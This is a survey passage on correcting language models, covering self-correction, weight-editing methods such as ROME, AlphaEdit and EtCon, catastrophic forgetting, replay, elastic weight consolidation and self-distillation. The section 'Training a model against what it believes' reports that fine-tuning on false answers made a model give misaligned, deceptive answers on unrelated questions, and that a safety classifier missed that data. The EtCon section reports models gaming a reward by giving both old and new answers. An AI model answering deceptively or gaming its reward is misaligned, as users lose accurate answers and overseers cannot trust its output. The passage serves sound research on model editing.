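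### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Every remedy so far requires somebody to notice the mistake. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. But the same year, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not yet correct their own reasoning. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) recounts that models often failed to improve their answers when asked to correct them without outside feedback.

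Part of the dispute comes from using "self-correction" for two abilities, correcting mistakes with outside information and correcting them without it. Some successful systems received outside information, such as search results or the output of a program they had written, so their gains do not show that a model can find its own mistakes unaided. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* also argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task.

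*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates finding errors from repairing them. Models were shown their own wrong solutions to arithmetic problems and asked whether each was correct. They were then asked to fix the solutions, with or without being told which step was wrong.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Fixed without help | Fixed when told the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
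| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Both models recognised far more mistakes than they could repair, and having a mistake's location did not reliably help them repair it. The recognition rates may overstate the models' ability, because every solution in this test was wrong and a model that always answered "wrong" would have scored 100%. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, too few for a precise comparison.

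A formula from Sinha and colleagues shows how much repair matters in long tasks. If each step is correct with probability $p$ and any error ruins the task, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it immediately repaired 27% of its errors, roughly GPT-3.5's rate without help, it would have an even chance of completing 95 steps with no unrepaired error. If it repaired 90%, the number would be 693. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, so they are too high for models that make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors.

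Asking models to check their work more often has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain length. Hard problems may cause both, so this does not prove that the extra length lowers accuracy.

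Developers can also train models directly to correct their own errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes SCoRe, a method Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024 that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers over several turns. Such training aims to make a model fix an error in its earlier output, whereas ordinary training encourages it to continue in the same way.

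Checking work against an outside result can expose mistakes that the agent would miss on rereading. In Şenol's long conversations, the models' answers remained fairly coherent and consistent while their accuracy collapsed, so rereading them for contradictions would have missed much of the problem. Running a program against tests, or pushing a door to see whether it opens, gives a result that does not depend on how convincing the agent's work looks. This may be one reason why the models in the ARC-AGI-3 study, which could see the effects of their moves, corrected most of their wrong conclusions in the games they completed. After a failed test, the agent still has to work out the cause. A comment from a person is weaker evidence of a mistake, because models also give way to unfounded criticism.

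### What has improved in newer models

Of these failures, making new errors after seeing old ones has declined most clearly, at least on the running sum. Early commitment has been harder to reduce. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2025, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. A model doing the running sum can ignore its earlier answers and recalculate from the words it was given, but in Laban's conversations it first has to separate what the user said from what it assumed. The reasoning models also wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

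Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the article describes the new drop as relative to performance with all the pieces in one message, and the original drop measured that way would have been about 36%.

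Li and colleagues likewise found that the size of the drop varied with the model and the task, and that models that did better when given the whole instruction were not necessarily more robust in conversation. Letting models look up documents does not remove the problem either, although *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly all its accuracy. For some retrieval methods, consolidating the conversation eliminated the gap.

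Training can also reduce early commitment. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a method that recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost when arithmetic tasks were revealed in pieces. The smallest model trained this way became worse at tasks given all at once, possibly because it had too little capacity to learn the new behaviour without losing some of the old.

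## Correcting knowledge held in a network's weights

Starting a new conversation clears a model's context but does not change its weights. Suppose engineers have trained the delivery robot's language model on old delivery logs, and its output now describes the east door as locked whenever the subject comes up. Restarting the model does not change this output.

There are four ways to correct a robot's language model when it is wrong about whether the east door sticks. One is to fine-tune it on questions about the door paired with the right answer. Another is to have a second language model write many synthetic documents, such as maintenance reports and messages between tenants, that take it for granted that the door sticks, and train the robot's model on those. A third is to use a locate-and-edit method, which looks for the weights that seem to hold the fact and calculates a change to them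 directly. The fourth is to leave the weights alone and put "the east door sticks" into the context whenever it matters.

With any of the first three methods, the model can use the correction without looking it up. If the engineers supply the correction from outside the model, the old answer stays in the weights, and the agent can give it again whenever it fails to retrieve the new one.

### Reading a layer as a lookup table

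Locate-and-edit methods are based on the idea that a few middle layers of a language model store facts like a table of keys and values. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence for this. A subject's name produces a key, which is a list of numbers, and the layer turns that key into a value, another list of numbers that later layers use to form the answer.

Researchers find these layers by causal tracing. In the original version, they run the model normally and save its internal activity, then garble the subject's name so that the model gives a wrong answer. They restore the saved activity in one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activity brings back the right answer, that layer probably matters for that fact.

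ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits one such layer. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, a key $k$ produces the value $v = Wk$. The editor first measures the key $k^*$ that the model produces for the subject, here the east door. It then searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, it looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v^*$ for this key and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

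$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k^* = v^*$$

The columns of $K$ are a sample of other keys, and $V$ contains their present values. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ confirms that the new matrix maps $k^*$ to $v^*$. The change is rank-one, meaning that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

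The change also affects other keys. For any key $k$, the value moves by the same $v^* - Wk^*$, multiplied by

$$\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Suppose keys have only two numbers, and the sample uses the first so much more heavily that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the east door's key is (1, 1), a subject with the key (1, 0) receives 1% of the change, while one with the key (0, 1) receives 99%. Without $C$, each would receive 50%. ROME therefore shifts side effects away from directions that many facts use and onto directions that few use. It can't protect a subject whose key is almost the same as the edited subject's, as with Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

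### Editing many facts and protecting others

MEMIT, a later method from Meng's group, inserts thousands of facts at once. It minimises the total error over old and new facts, and no longer requires each new fact to reach its target value exactly. It also spreads the change over several layers, so no single layer has to change much.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a stricter form of protection. The editor collects the keys of knowledge it wants to preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and calculates a projector $P$, a matrix that removes every direction those keys use. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, build on this method and write its central condition as

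$$\Delta = \Delta P \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the weights. If the protected keys in the small example are all multiples of (1, 0), the editor may change only what the layer does with the second number. It can still give the east door its new value, and the protected subjects do not move at all.

The guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$. In a real model, a large sample of keys uses nearly every direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate. AlphaEdit cannot edit a fact whose key lies entirely in the protected directions.

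### The fact changes but its consequences do not

When a fact in a model is edited, the facts that follow from it should change too. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, if Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They called these further changes ripple effects and introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test for them. The editing methods they tested often failed to produce ripple effects, and stating the new fact in the model's context gave the best results.

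Huang and colleagues tested five editors on the same benchmark, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit changed more of the related facts than ROME or MEMIT, but it also damaged the largest share of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2%). Protecting a general sample of keys evidently doesn't protect the facts most closely related to the edited one.

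Edits most often damaged other facts where many of the facts to be preserved lay close together in the model's representations. Huang and colleagues therefore plan the change to a fact together with the changes to its neighbours, and cancel the edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers. They report gains of at least 7% both in spreading changes to neighbouring facts and in preserving other facts.

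An edit can also change a model's output about unrelated subjects. Before editing, Baser and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of pairs of facts. They used the cosine, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The more two representations overlapped, the more an edit to one fact changed the model's output for the other. Across three models and five editors, the rank correlation between overlap and change in output was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. They chose pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation, and they measured shifts in output rather than wrong answers. Still, the comparison takes little compute, so it can be run before an edit to decide which other facts to check afterwards.

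Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) show in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* that a model can learn new facts and still usually fail to reason from them. They gave Qwen3-32B a batch of realistic changes, such as new heads of companies, using invented people the model could not already know. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model recalled 96.5% of the new facts when the question used the original wording, but it correctly answered only 4.3% of the questions that depended on them.

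One likely reason is that these methods attach each fact to a key. An edit that makes Robert Sterling the head of McDonald's changes the value attached to the key for McDonald's. The question "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" contains his name but not the company's, so it may never produce the edited key.

Gao and colleagues' own method trains the model to use the new fact. A language model first writes a background story that explains the change. The model to be corrected then writes questions that combine the new fact with things it already knows. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers them with the story in its context. The student learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. If $c$ is the story, $q$ a question and $r$ a response, training minimises the difference

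$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r\mid c,q)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(r\mid q)\big)$$

between the teacher, with weights $\theta$, and the student, with weights $\theta'$. The method thus moves a correction from the context into the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | New fact, reworded question | Questions that depend on it | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
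| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Teacher and student, questions that use the fact | 99.4 | 93.8 | 94.4 |

Gao and colleagues' questions explain only part of the advantage over AlphaEdit, because ordinary fine-tuning on many rewordings closed most of the gap. The questions mattered more when an answer required two or three new facts. In these cases, the model with written reasoning answered 99.0% correctly, compared with 84.4% after teacher-student training on direct questions and 37.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

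The results look better than those from GPT-J for some methods and far worse for others, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different models, questions and numbers of edits.

Implausible facts were harder to teach. On a benchmark with edits such as making Swedish the official language of Japan, the student's accuracy on questions that depended on the edited facts fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. In one case it recalled the new fact, labelled it fictional, and reverted to the old one. Training on the teacher's full reasoning as well as its answers raised accuracy to 83.0%. With the realistic changes, however, training on the reasoning lowered accuracy.

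In every comparison, giving the teacher a background story worked better than giving it only a bare statement of the fact. With only the bare statement, the teacher sometimes wrote that the fact conflicted with reality but that it would go along because the user wanted it to. A student trained on such remarks learns to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

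An agent that works for years would need many corrections, and each edit changes the weights that the next one starts from. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods handle repeated edits. Both used versions of Llama 3 8B and facts from ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. The table shows the percentage of new facts that the models got right.

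| Method | 1,000 edits, free answers | 8,000 edits, word-by-word scoring |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.8 | 36.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 16.2 |
| EtCon | 73.5 | – |
| RLEdit | – | 81.4 |
| HiEdit | – | 82.1 |

The two columns report results from different tests. In the EtCon experiments, the model wrote its own answer and another model judged it. The HiEdit test counted the tokens of the target answer that the model ranked first. An unedited model scored 36.6% on the HiEdit test and 2.8% when it wrote its own answers, so HiEdit's higher figure does not show that it is the better method. HiEdit's lead over RLEdit on ZsRE was small.

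Free-form answers are harder to correct because errors build on one another. Most editing methods train and test a model with the correct preceding words already in place. When the model writes its own answer, it may begin with words that lead back to the old fact.

EtCon corrects a fact in two stages. The first fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers and limits how much each edit can change the model. In the second, the model writes several complete answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that reach the new fact without contradicting themselves. On a set of invented facts, the first stage alone produced the new answer in only 3.3% of cases, and both stages together produced it in 67.1%.

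Much of EtCon's lead comes from its second stage, which the other methods in the table did not have. When Li and colleagues added this stage to other methods, accuracy on ZsRE rose from 18.7% to 50.4% for AlphaEdit and from 16.6% to 62.9% for plain fine-tuning. It rose only from 2.8% to 5.2% for an unedited model, so the second stage seems to help a model use facts that an edit has already stored. It can't repair a model that editing has ruined. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit scored zero on another set of questions, both before and after the second stage.

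The reward also had to penalize unnecessary text, because models otherwise learned to give both the old answer and the new one. When the reward did not include consistency, some models stated the correct answer and immediately took it back.

Before any editing begins, HiEdit trains a small helper network on long sequences of edits in which earlier edits also have to survive. For each fact, the helper selects about half of the candidate layers and calculates a change to them. On a measure of how well the earliest edits survived, HiEdit scored 75.2%, compared with 70.7% for RLEdit, which has a similar helper but changes every layer, and 9.1% for AlphaEdit. The choice of layers mainly protects other knowledge. When layers were chosen at random, accuracy on unrelated facts dropped from 48.4% to 30.3%, while accuracy on the new facts fell only from 82.1% to 81.0%.

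Neither EtCon nor HiEdit solves the problem of keeping a model accurate through long use. EtCon's accuracy fell from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000, and it reached only 24.2% on questions that required two steps of reasoning from an edited fact. HiEdit reached 31.7% on invented facts under strict scoring, though this was higher than AlphaEdit's 11.6%.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

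The engineers may also want to teach the robot's model about new people and rooms. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that adding new facts can damage a model's existing knowledge, even when no old fact has to change.

In one study, researchers trained a small language model on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests used sentences the model had not seen, so it could not succeed by repeating its training text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse. With longer training, the model did begin to learn about the new people.

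Part of the difficulty was that as soon as the model had learned facts about some people, it also began to make confident but wrong guesses about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning had to undo those guesses before it could teach the right answers.

Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped the model recover, but it did not prevent the initial drop. General methods against forgetting may do better. Zucchet and colleagues also looked for where the damage occurs. The model's attention patterns, which control how it gathers information from the text, hardly changed, and a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention showed the same drop. They concluded that new facts mainly overwrite the key-value memories in the feed-forward layers, which ROME edits.

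The model had only 44 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in Llama 3 8B, and the facts it learned were all unrelated. A larger model may have more room for new facts, and those that fit what it already knows may do less harm. Still, the experiment shows that engineers need to test whether a model retains old facts after learning new ones, even when the two have no logical connection.

### Denials that teach the claim

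Synthetic documents can also strengthen a false belief they are meant to correct. An engineer who wants the model to stop believing that the east door is locked might train it on texts that repeat the claim and warn that it is false. Mayne and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect* that training on documents that flagged a claim as false raised the model's belief in it from 2.5% to 88.6%. Documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

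Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for predicting every word in a document, including the words of a false claim. A warning elsewhere in the document may teach the model what such documents look like without changing the model's output about the claim. It is probably safer to state the truth directly. For example, a report that the east door sticks and needs a firm push contains nothing false for the model to learn.

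The same caution applies to training logs. Several of the memory systems that Shen and colleagues tested keep revoked entries and mark them as invalid. A model later trained on that memory may learn the entries but not that they are invalid.

### Training a model against what it believes

A correction can also change unrelated behaviour. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one field can make it misaligned, meaning it gives harmful or deceptive answers in other fields too. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on false but harmless answers has the same effect.

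Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of severity. For example, a mild error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a severe one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the most severe. The model's general abilities declined little.

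More absurd answers are also harder to believe, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. A second experiment came closer to knowledge editing. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly favored the true outcome, and trained it on a false outcome for one event at a time. They produced the training answers in two ways, either by telling the model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false, or by describing a world in which it was true, with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

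The story led to less misalignment than the instruction for 11 of the 12 events. The researchers also fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that still represented the true outcome more strongly gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Stating one thing while representing another may therefore cause the misalignment, though the two kinds of training answers also differed in wording.

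Filters would not have caught the problem. One safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the false answers, compared with at least 76% in data containing openly harmful advice.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update can carry the same risk, because a model can't distinguish new information that contradicts its beliefs from a falsehood. They did not test this. Every statement in their experiments that contradicted the model's beliefs was also false, and they left out events after the model's training data ends. They also fine-tuned only on questions and answers, so we don't know whether synthetic documents have the same effect.

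Although the two teams measured different things, their result agrees with Gao and colleagues' that a model learns a fact more fully when the training data explains it. If a carpenter planes the east door on Friday, the engineers should include the repair and its date in the training texts, rather than only pairing the question "Does the east door stick?" with "No". The explanation also allows the model to answer that the door stuck on Tuesday.

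### Which consequences should change?

All these tests assume that researchers know which other beliefs should change after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that researchers have no clear standard for this. They point out that model editing is a form of belief revision, and that philosophers have not settled how beliefs should be revised.

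The right consequences of an edit depend on background beliefs and on context that the edit request leaves out. Suppose an editor makes Swedish the official language of Japan. Japanese road signs might then be in Swedish, or the change might be a legal formality that nobody has noticed. The edited sentence doesn't settle which, and neither does logic, for the same reason that logic couldn't settle whether the robot should give up its belief about the lock or its belief about visitors and keys.

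Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs of its own to revise. Because the model has learned to continue texts by many writers who disagree, an edit might change what it takes to be true or only its prediction of what one kind of writer would say. It is also unclear whether a model should accept every edit, however implausible, and how an editor should move a probability from 60% to 80% instead of replacing one answer with another.

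One reply is that many useful edits don't need a complete theory of belief revision. If a company moves its headquarters from Paris to Rome, any sensible theory would imply that the headquarters are now in Italy. Researchers can limit benchmarks to such consequences. This works for facts linked by definition or simple logic, but it leaves out consequences that are only probable, such as the company's staff now speaking Italian. The GPT-J figures also depend on a list of which related facts should change, and a different list could give different rates.

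Another reply is to give the model the missing context. Gao and colleagues' stories explain how a change came about, which rules out many of the possible worlds that a bare statement of the change leaves open. The writer of the story then decides what follows from the change, so that problem has to be solved in the text instead of by the editing method.

Hase and colleagues generated a set of facts with known statistical links and trained a small model on them, so that they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian would believe after each edit. The edits changed the chosen fact but often failed to shift related probabilities as they should have. This method gives researchers an exact standard in an artificial world, but no such calculation exists for everything a large model has learned.

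The objection is most serious for methods that write a single sentence into the weights, because the user can't see which consequences the model has drawn. A correction in the context leaves the same uncertainty about what follows, but the model can explain how it reasons from the correction, and the user can add whatever is missing.

### Choosing a method

Engineers should normally put the correction in the model's context rather than in its weights. A correction such as "The east door sticks" concerns one building, may be outdated next week, and takes only a few words of context. If it turns out to be wrong, they can delete it without working out what else it changed.

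Engineers have reason to change the weights if so many tasks require the fact that looking it up is impractical, or if the model keeps giving the old answer even when the new one is in its context. Training on varied, connected text is then the best-supported choice. The text should state the correct fact directly, explain why it differs from the model's earlier answer, and include questions that can be answered only by using it. The engineers should also mix in older material and keep a copy of the previous weights. Gao and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, which engineers can remove if the correction goes wrong.

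Locate-and-edit methods suit a narrower case, when engineers need to change a few direct answers quickly and can check the neighbouring facts by hand. They should first check the facts whose representations overlap most with that of the edited fact. For a steady flow of corrections, ROME and MEMIT are poor choices, and AlphaEdit's results vary too much between models to rely on. EtCon and HiEdit work better, but it may be simpler to keep the corrections in an external store and train them into the model together once they have proved stable.

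## Protecting sound knowledge and the ability to keep learning

Retraining a robot's network to correct its belief about the east door changes weights that the network also uses for other doors. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. It can also cause loss of plasticity, in which the network gets worse at learning anything new, so later corrections take more training or fail.

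Most methods that protect a network against forgetting keep it close to its earlier state. This helps if that state was right, but it makes mistakes in that state harder to correct.

### How training on one door changes another

A network with three weights can show forgetting. Suppose one weight applies to every door, one to doors in the east wing and one to doors in the north wing. The network predicts how hard the robot must push a door by adding the weights that apply to it. All three start at zero. The engineers first train the network on the north door, which needs 20 newtons, and the weights become 10, 0 and 10. They then train it on the east door, which needs 60 newtons. The network predicts 10, so training splits the error of 50 equally between the two weights that the east door uses, and the weights become 35, 25 and 10. The network now predicts 45 newtons for the north door instead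 of the correct 20.

The prediction for the east door is now right, but the prediction for the north door has risen from 20 to 45, although the robot has learned nothing new about that door. For a network that only adds up weighted inputs, a training step on case B changes the prediction for case A by

$$\Delta \hat y_A = \alpha\, e_B\; x_A^\top x_B$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $e_B$ is the error on case B, and the last term measures how much the inputs overlap. Here the step size is 0.5, the error is 50 and the overlap is 1, which gives the change of 25.

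The network could represent both facts. With weights of 10, 50 and 10, it would predict 20 newtons for the north door and 60 for the east door. Training on one door at a time caused the damage.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 how a neural network can lose earlier knowledge when it learns something new. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

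### Replay

The simplest protection is to keep some old examples and mix them into the new training, which researchers call replay. In the three-weight network, one more round of training on the north door and then the east door lowers the north door's prediction from 45 to 26.3 newtons, with the east door's still at 60. A second round lowers the north door's prediction to 21.6, and a third to 20.4.

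Replay has a counterpart in the theory of complementary learning systems in the brain, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus records single episodes quickly, and the neocortex learns general patterns slowly as the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates those episodes among other experience. In one of their simulations, a network that knew about several birds and fish had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone disrupted what the network knew about the other animals. Training on the penguin mixed with the other animals took longer but caused much less disruption.

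Models can forget much less if they replay even a few old examples while learning new tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on eight tasks in turn, including summarising meetings and completing Python code. With plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 13.9 points lower on each earlier task after the last task than it had just after learning that earlier task. Replaying old examples equal to 1% of the new data reduced the loss to 4.3 points. Some of what a model loses may be only the expected answer format. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result that ten old examples were enough to restore it.

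Replay becomes harder to manage as an agent gains experience, because the agent has more to rehearse. It also requires the old data, which engineers may no longer have.

### Cleaning the replayed examples

Replay preserves false examples as well as true ones. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an idealised model with one old behaviour and one new one. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the fine-tuning examples shows the old behaviour, the model that best fits the data produces that behaviour with probability $\lambda$. By the same arithmetic, if a tenth of the examples about the east door still describe it as locked, the retrained network should output "locked" about a tenth of the time.

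Before replaying old data, engineers should search it for the mistake and for anything derived from the mistake, such as delivery plans that assume an unlocked door is locked. Where they can, they should correct the wrong answer instead of deleting the example. Deleting the example only stops training from reinforcing the mistake, while correcting it also trains the network to give the right answer. If the door was locked until Friday, the old examples were correct at the time but need dates.

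A model with a false belief will write that belief into the examples it generates, so those examples need an outside check. Chen and colleagues had each model answer old questions after every task, then replayed only its best answers. They chose these either by the task's scoring rule, which usually compares an answer with a reference answer, or by the model's confidence. Both methods reduced forgetting by about half compared with replaying the original examples. Replaying the lowest-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the originals.

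The confidence rule did almost as well as the scoring rule and needs no reference answers. But Chen and colleagues did not plant any false beliefs in their models. If a model were wrongly certain that the east door is locked, the confidence rule would select that answer for replay.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Engineers without the old data can instead restrict how far the weights move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a way to do this, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They took the idea from evidence that the brain protects the connections that hold earlier learning. When a network moves from task A to task B, training minimises

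$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. The second penalizes moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from $\theta_{A,i}$, its value after task A. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $F_i$, which comes from the Fisher information, measures how much the network's predictions on task A depend on that weight. The higher a weight's $F_i$, the larger the penalty for moving it, so learning the new task mostly changes weights that matter little to task A.

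To see the effect on a correction, take a single weight whose old value, 0, makes the network treat the east door as locked. The right value is 1. Let the new error be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which has a curvature of 1, and let the penalty have a strength of $\lambda F = 4$. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac42\,\theta^2$$

The slope is $(\theta-1)+4\theta$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.2$, so the weight stops a fifth of the way to the right value. More training on the same data won't move it further, because the new data and the penalty pull in opposite directions with equal strength, 0.8. Mixing four old, wrong examples with every new one would stop the weight at the same place.

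The penalty depends on how much the old predictions relied on the weight, not on whether they were correct, so the method protects incorrect predictions as strongly as correct ones. Lowering $\lambda$ would allow the correction, but it would also weaken the protection for everything else the network has learned.

A more selective remedy is to calculate $F$ only from examples the engineers trust. Suppose three quarters of the penalty's strength comes from logs that wrongly record the door as locked, and the rest from sound records that depend on the same weight. Removing the wrong logs lowers the strength from 4 to 1, and the weight reaches 0.5. The remaining resistance protects real knowledge, and in a larger network other weights can make up the difference.

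In a study with the same title as the original, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) retested the method on images of handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels shuffled. The method greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the network's learning of new tasks. The tests used only correct labels, so they measured the benefit of the penalty but not the harm it does when the old knowledge is wrong.

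### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a language model forgets also depends on who wrote the answers it trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers from people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call training on the model's own current output "on-policy."

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability.

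They explain this by how far training moves a model's answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In a small test network, the new task was to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit.

Suppose that, for an image of a 4, such a network gives a 55% probability to "4", 5% to "0" and 40% to "9". Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "0", so it removes "9" and can leave the other two in their original ratio, at about 92% and 8%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that label every even image "0" moves the network to 100% for "0". Both networks are now fully accurate, but the first has a KL divergence of about 0.5 from the original and the second about 3.0.

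In the test network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Further tests suggested that the answers used for training mattered more than the training algorithm. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also penalises wrong ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal do not know why a larger KL divergence damages earlier knowledge, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

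On-policy training can strengthen only answers that the model already produces, which limits its use for corrections. Suppose the east door is unlocked, but a model answers "locked" 999 times in 1,000. If it generates eight answers to each question, the chance that any of them is right is about 0.8%. The model can't learn much from rewards until somebody supplies the correct answer.

### Self-distillation

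Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, supply that answer through the context. Like Gao and colleagues' method, their method, SDFT, trains a student to match a teacher, but the SDFT teacher sees a worked example from an expert instead of a background story. The student answers the question without the example, and training moves its probabilities for each word of its own answer towards the teacher's.

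The worked examples made the teacher much more capable. On a tool-use test, the model chose the right tool call 42% of the time without an example and every time with one. With an example, its answers also stayed closer to the original model's than the answers of a model fine-tuned on the examples did.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, in percent, after it learned to answer chemistry questions. The score for earlier abilities is the average across six general tests of skills such as following instructions and writing code.

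| Method | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| The same, then extra training to restore lost abilities | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 |

Following instructions suffered most. The model's score on that test fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 66.8 after SDFT.

SDFT also worked for new facts. The model was trained on material about natural disasters that happened after its original training, then answered questions without seeing the articles. After SDFT, it got every detail right on 89% of the questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles alone. On questions that depended on the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed aid, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

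SDFT takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, because the student has to write an answer to every question. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its context. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues used only expert examples and left noisy ones to future work. If the teacher is given a wrong example, the student will probably learn the mistake.

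### Later tests of these methods

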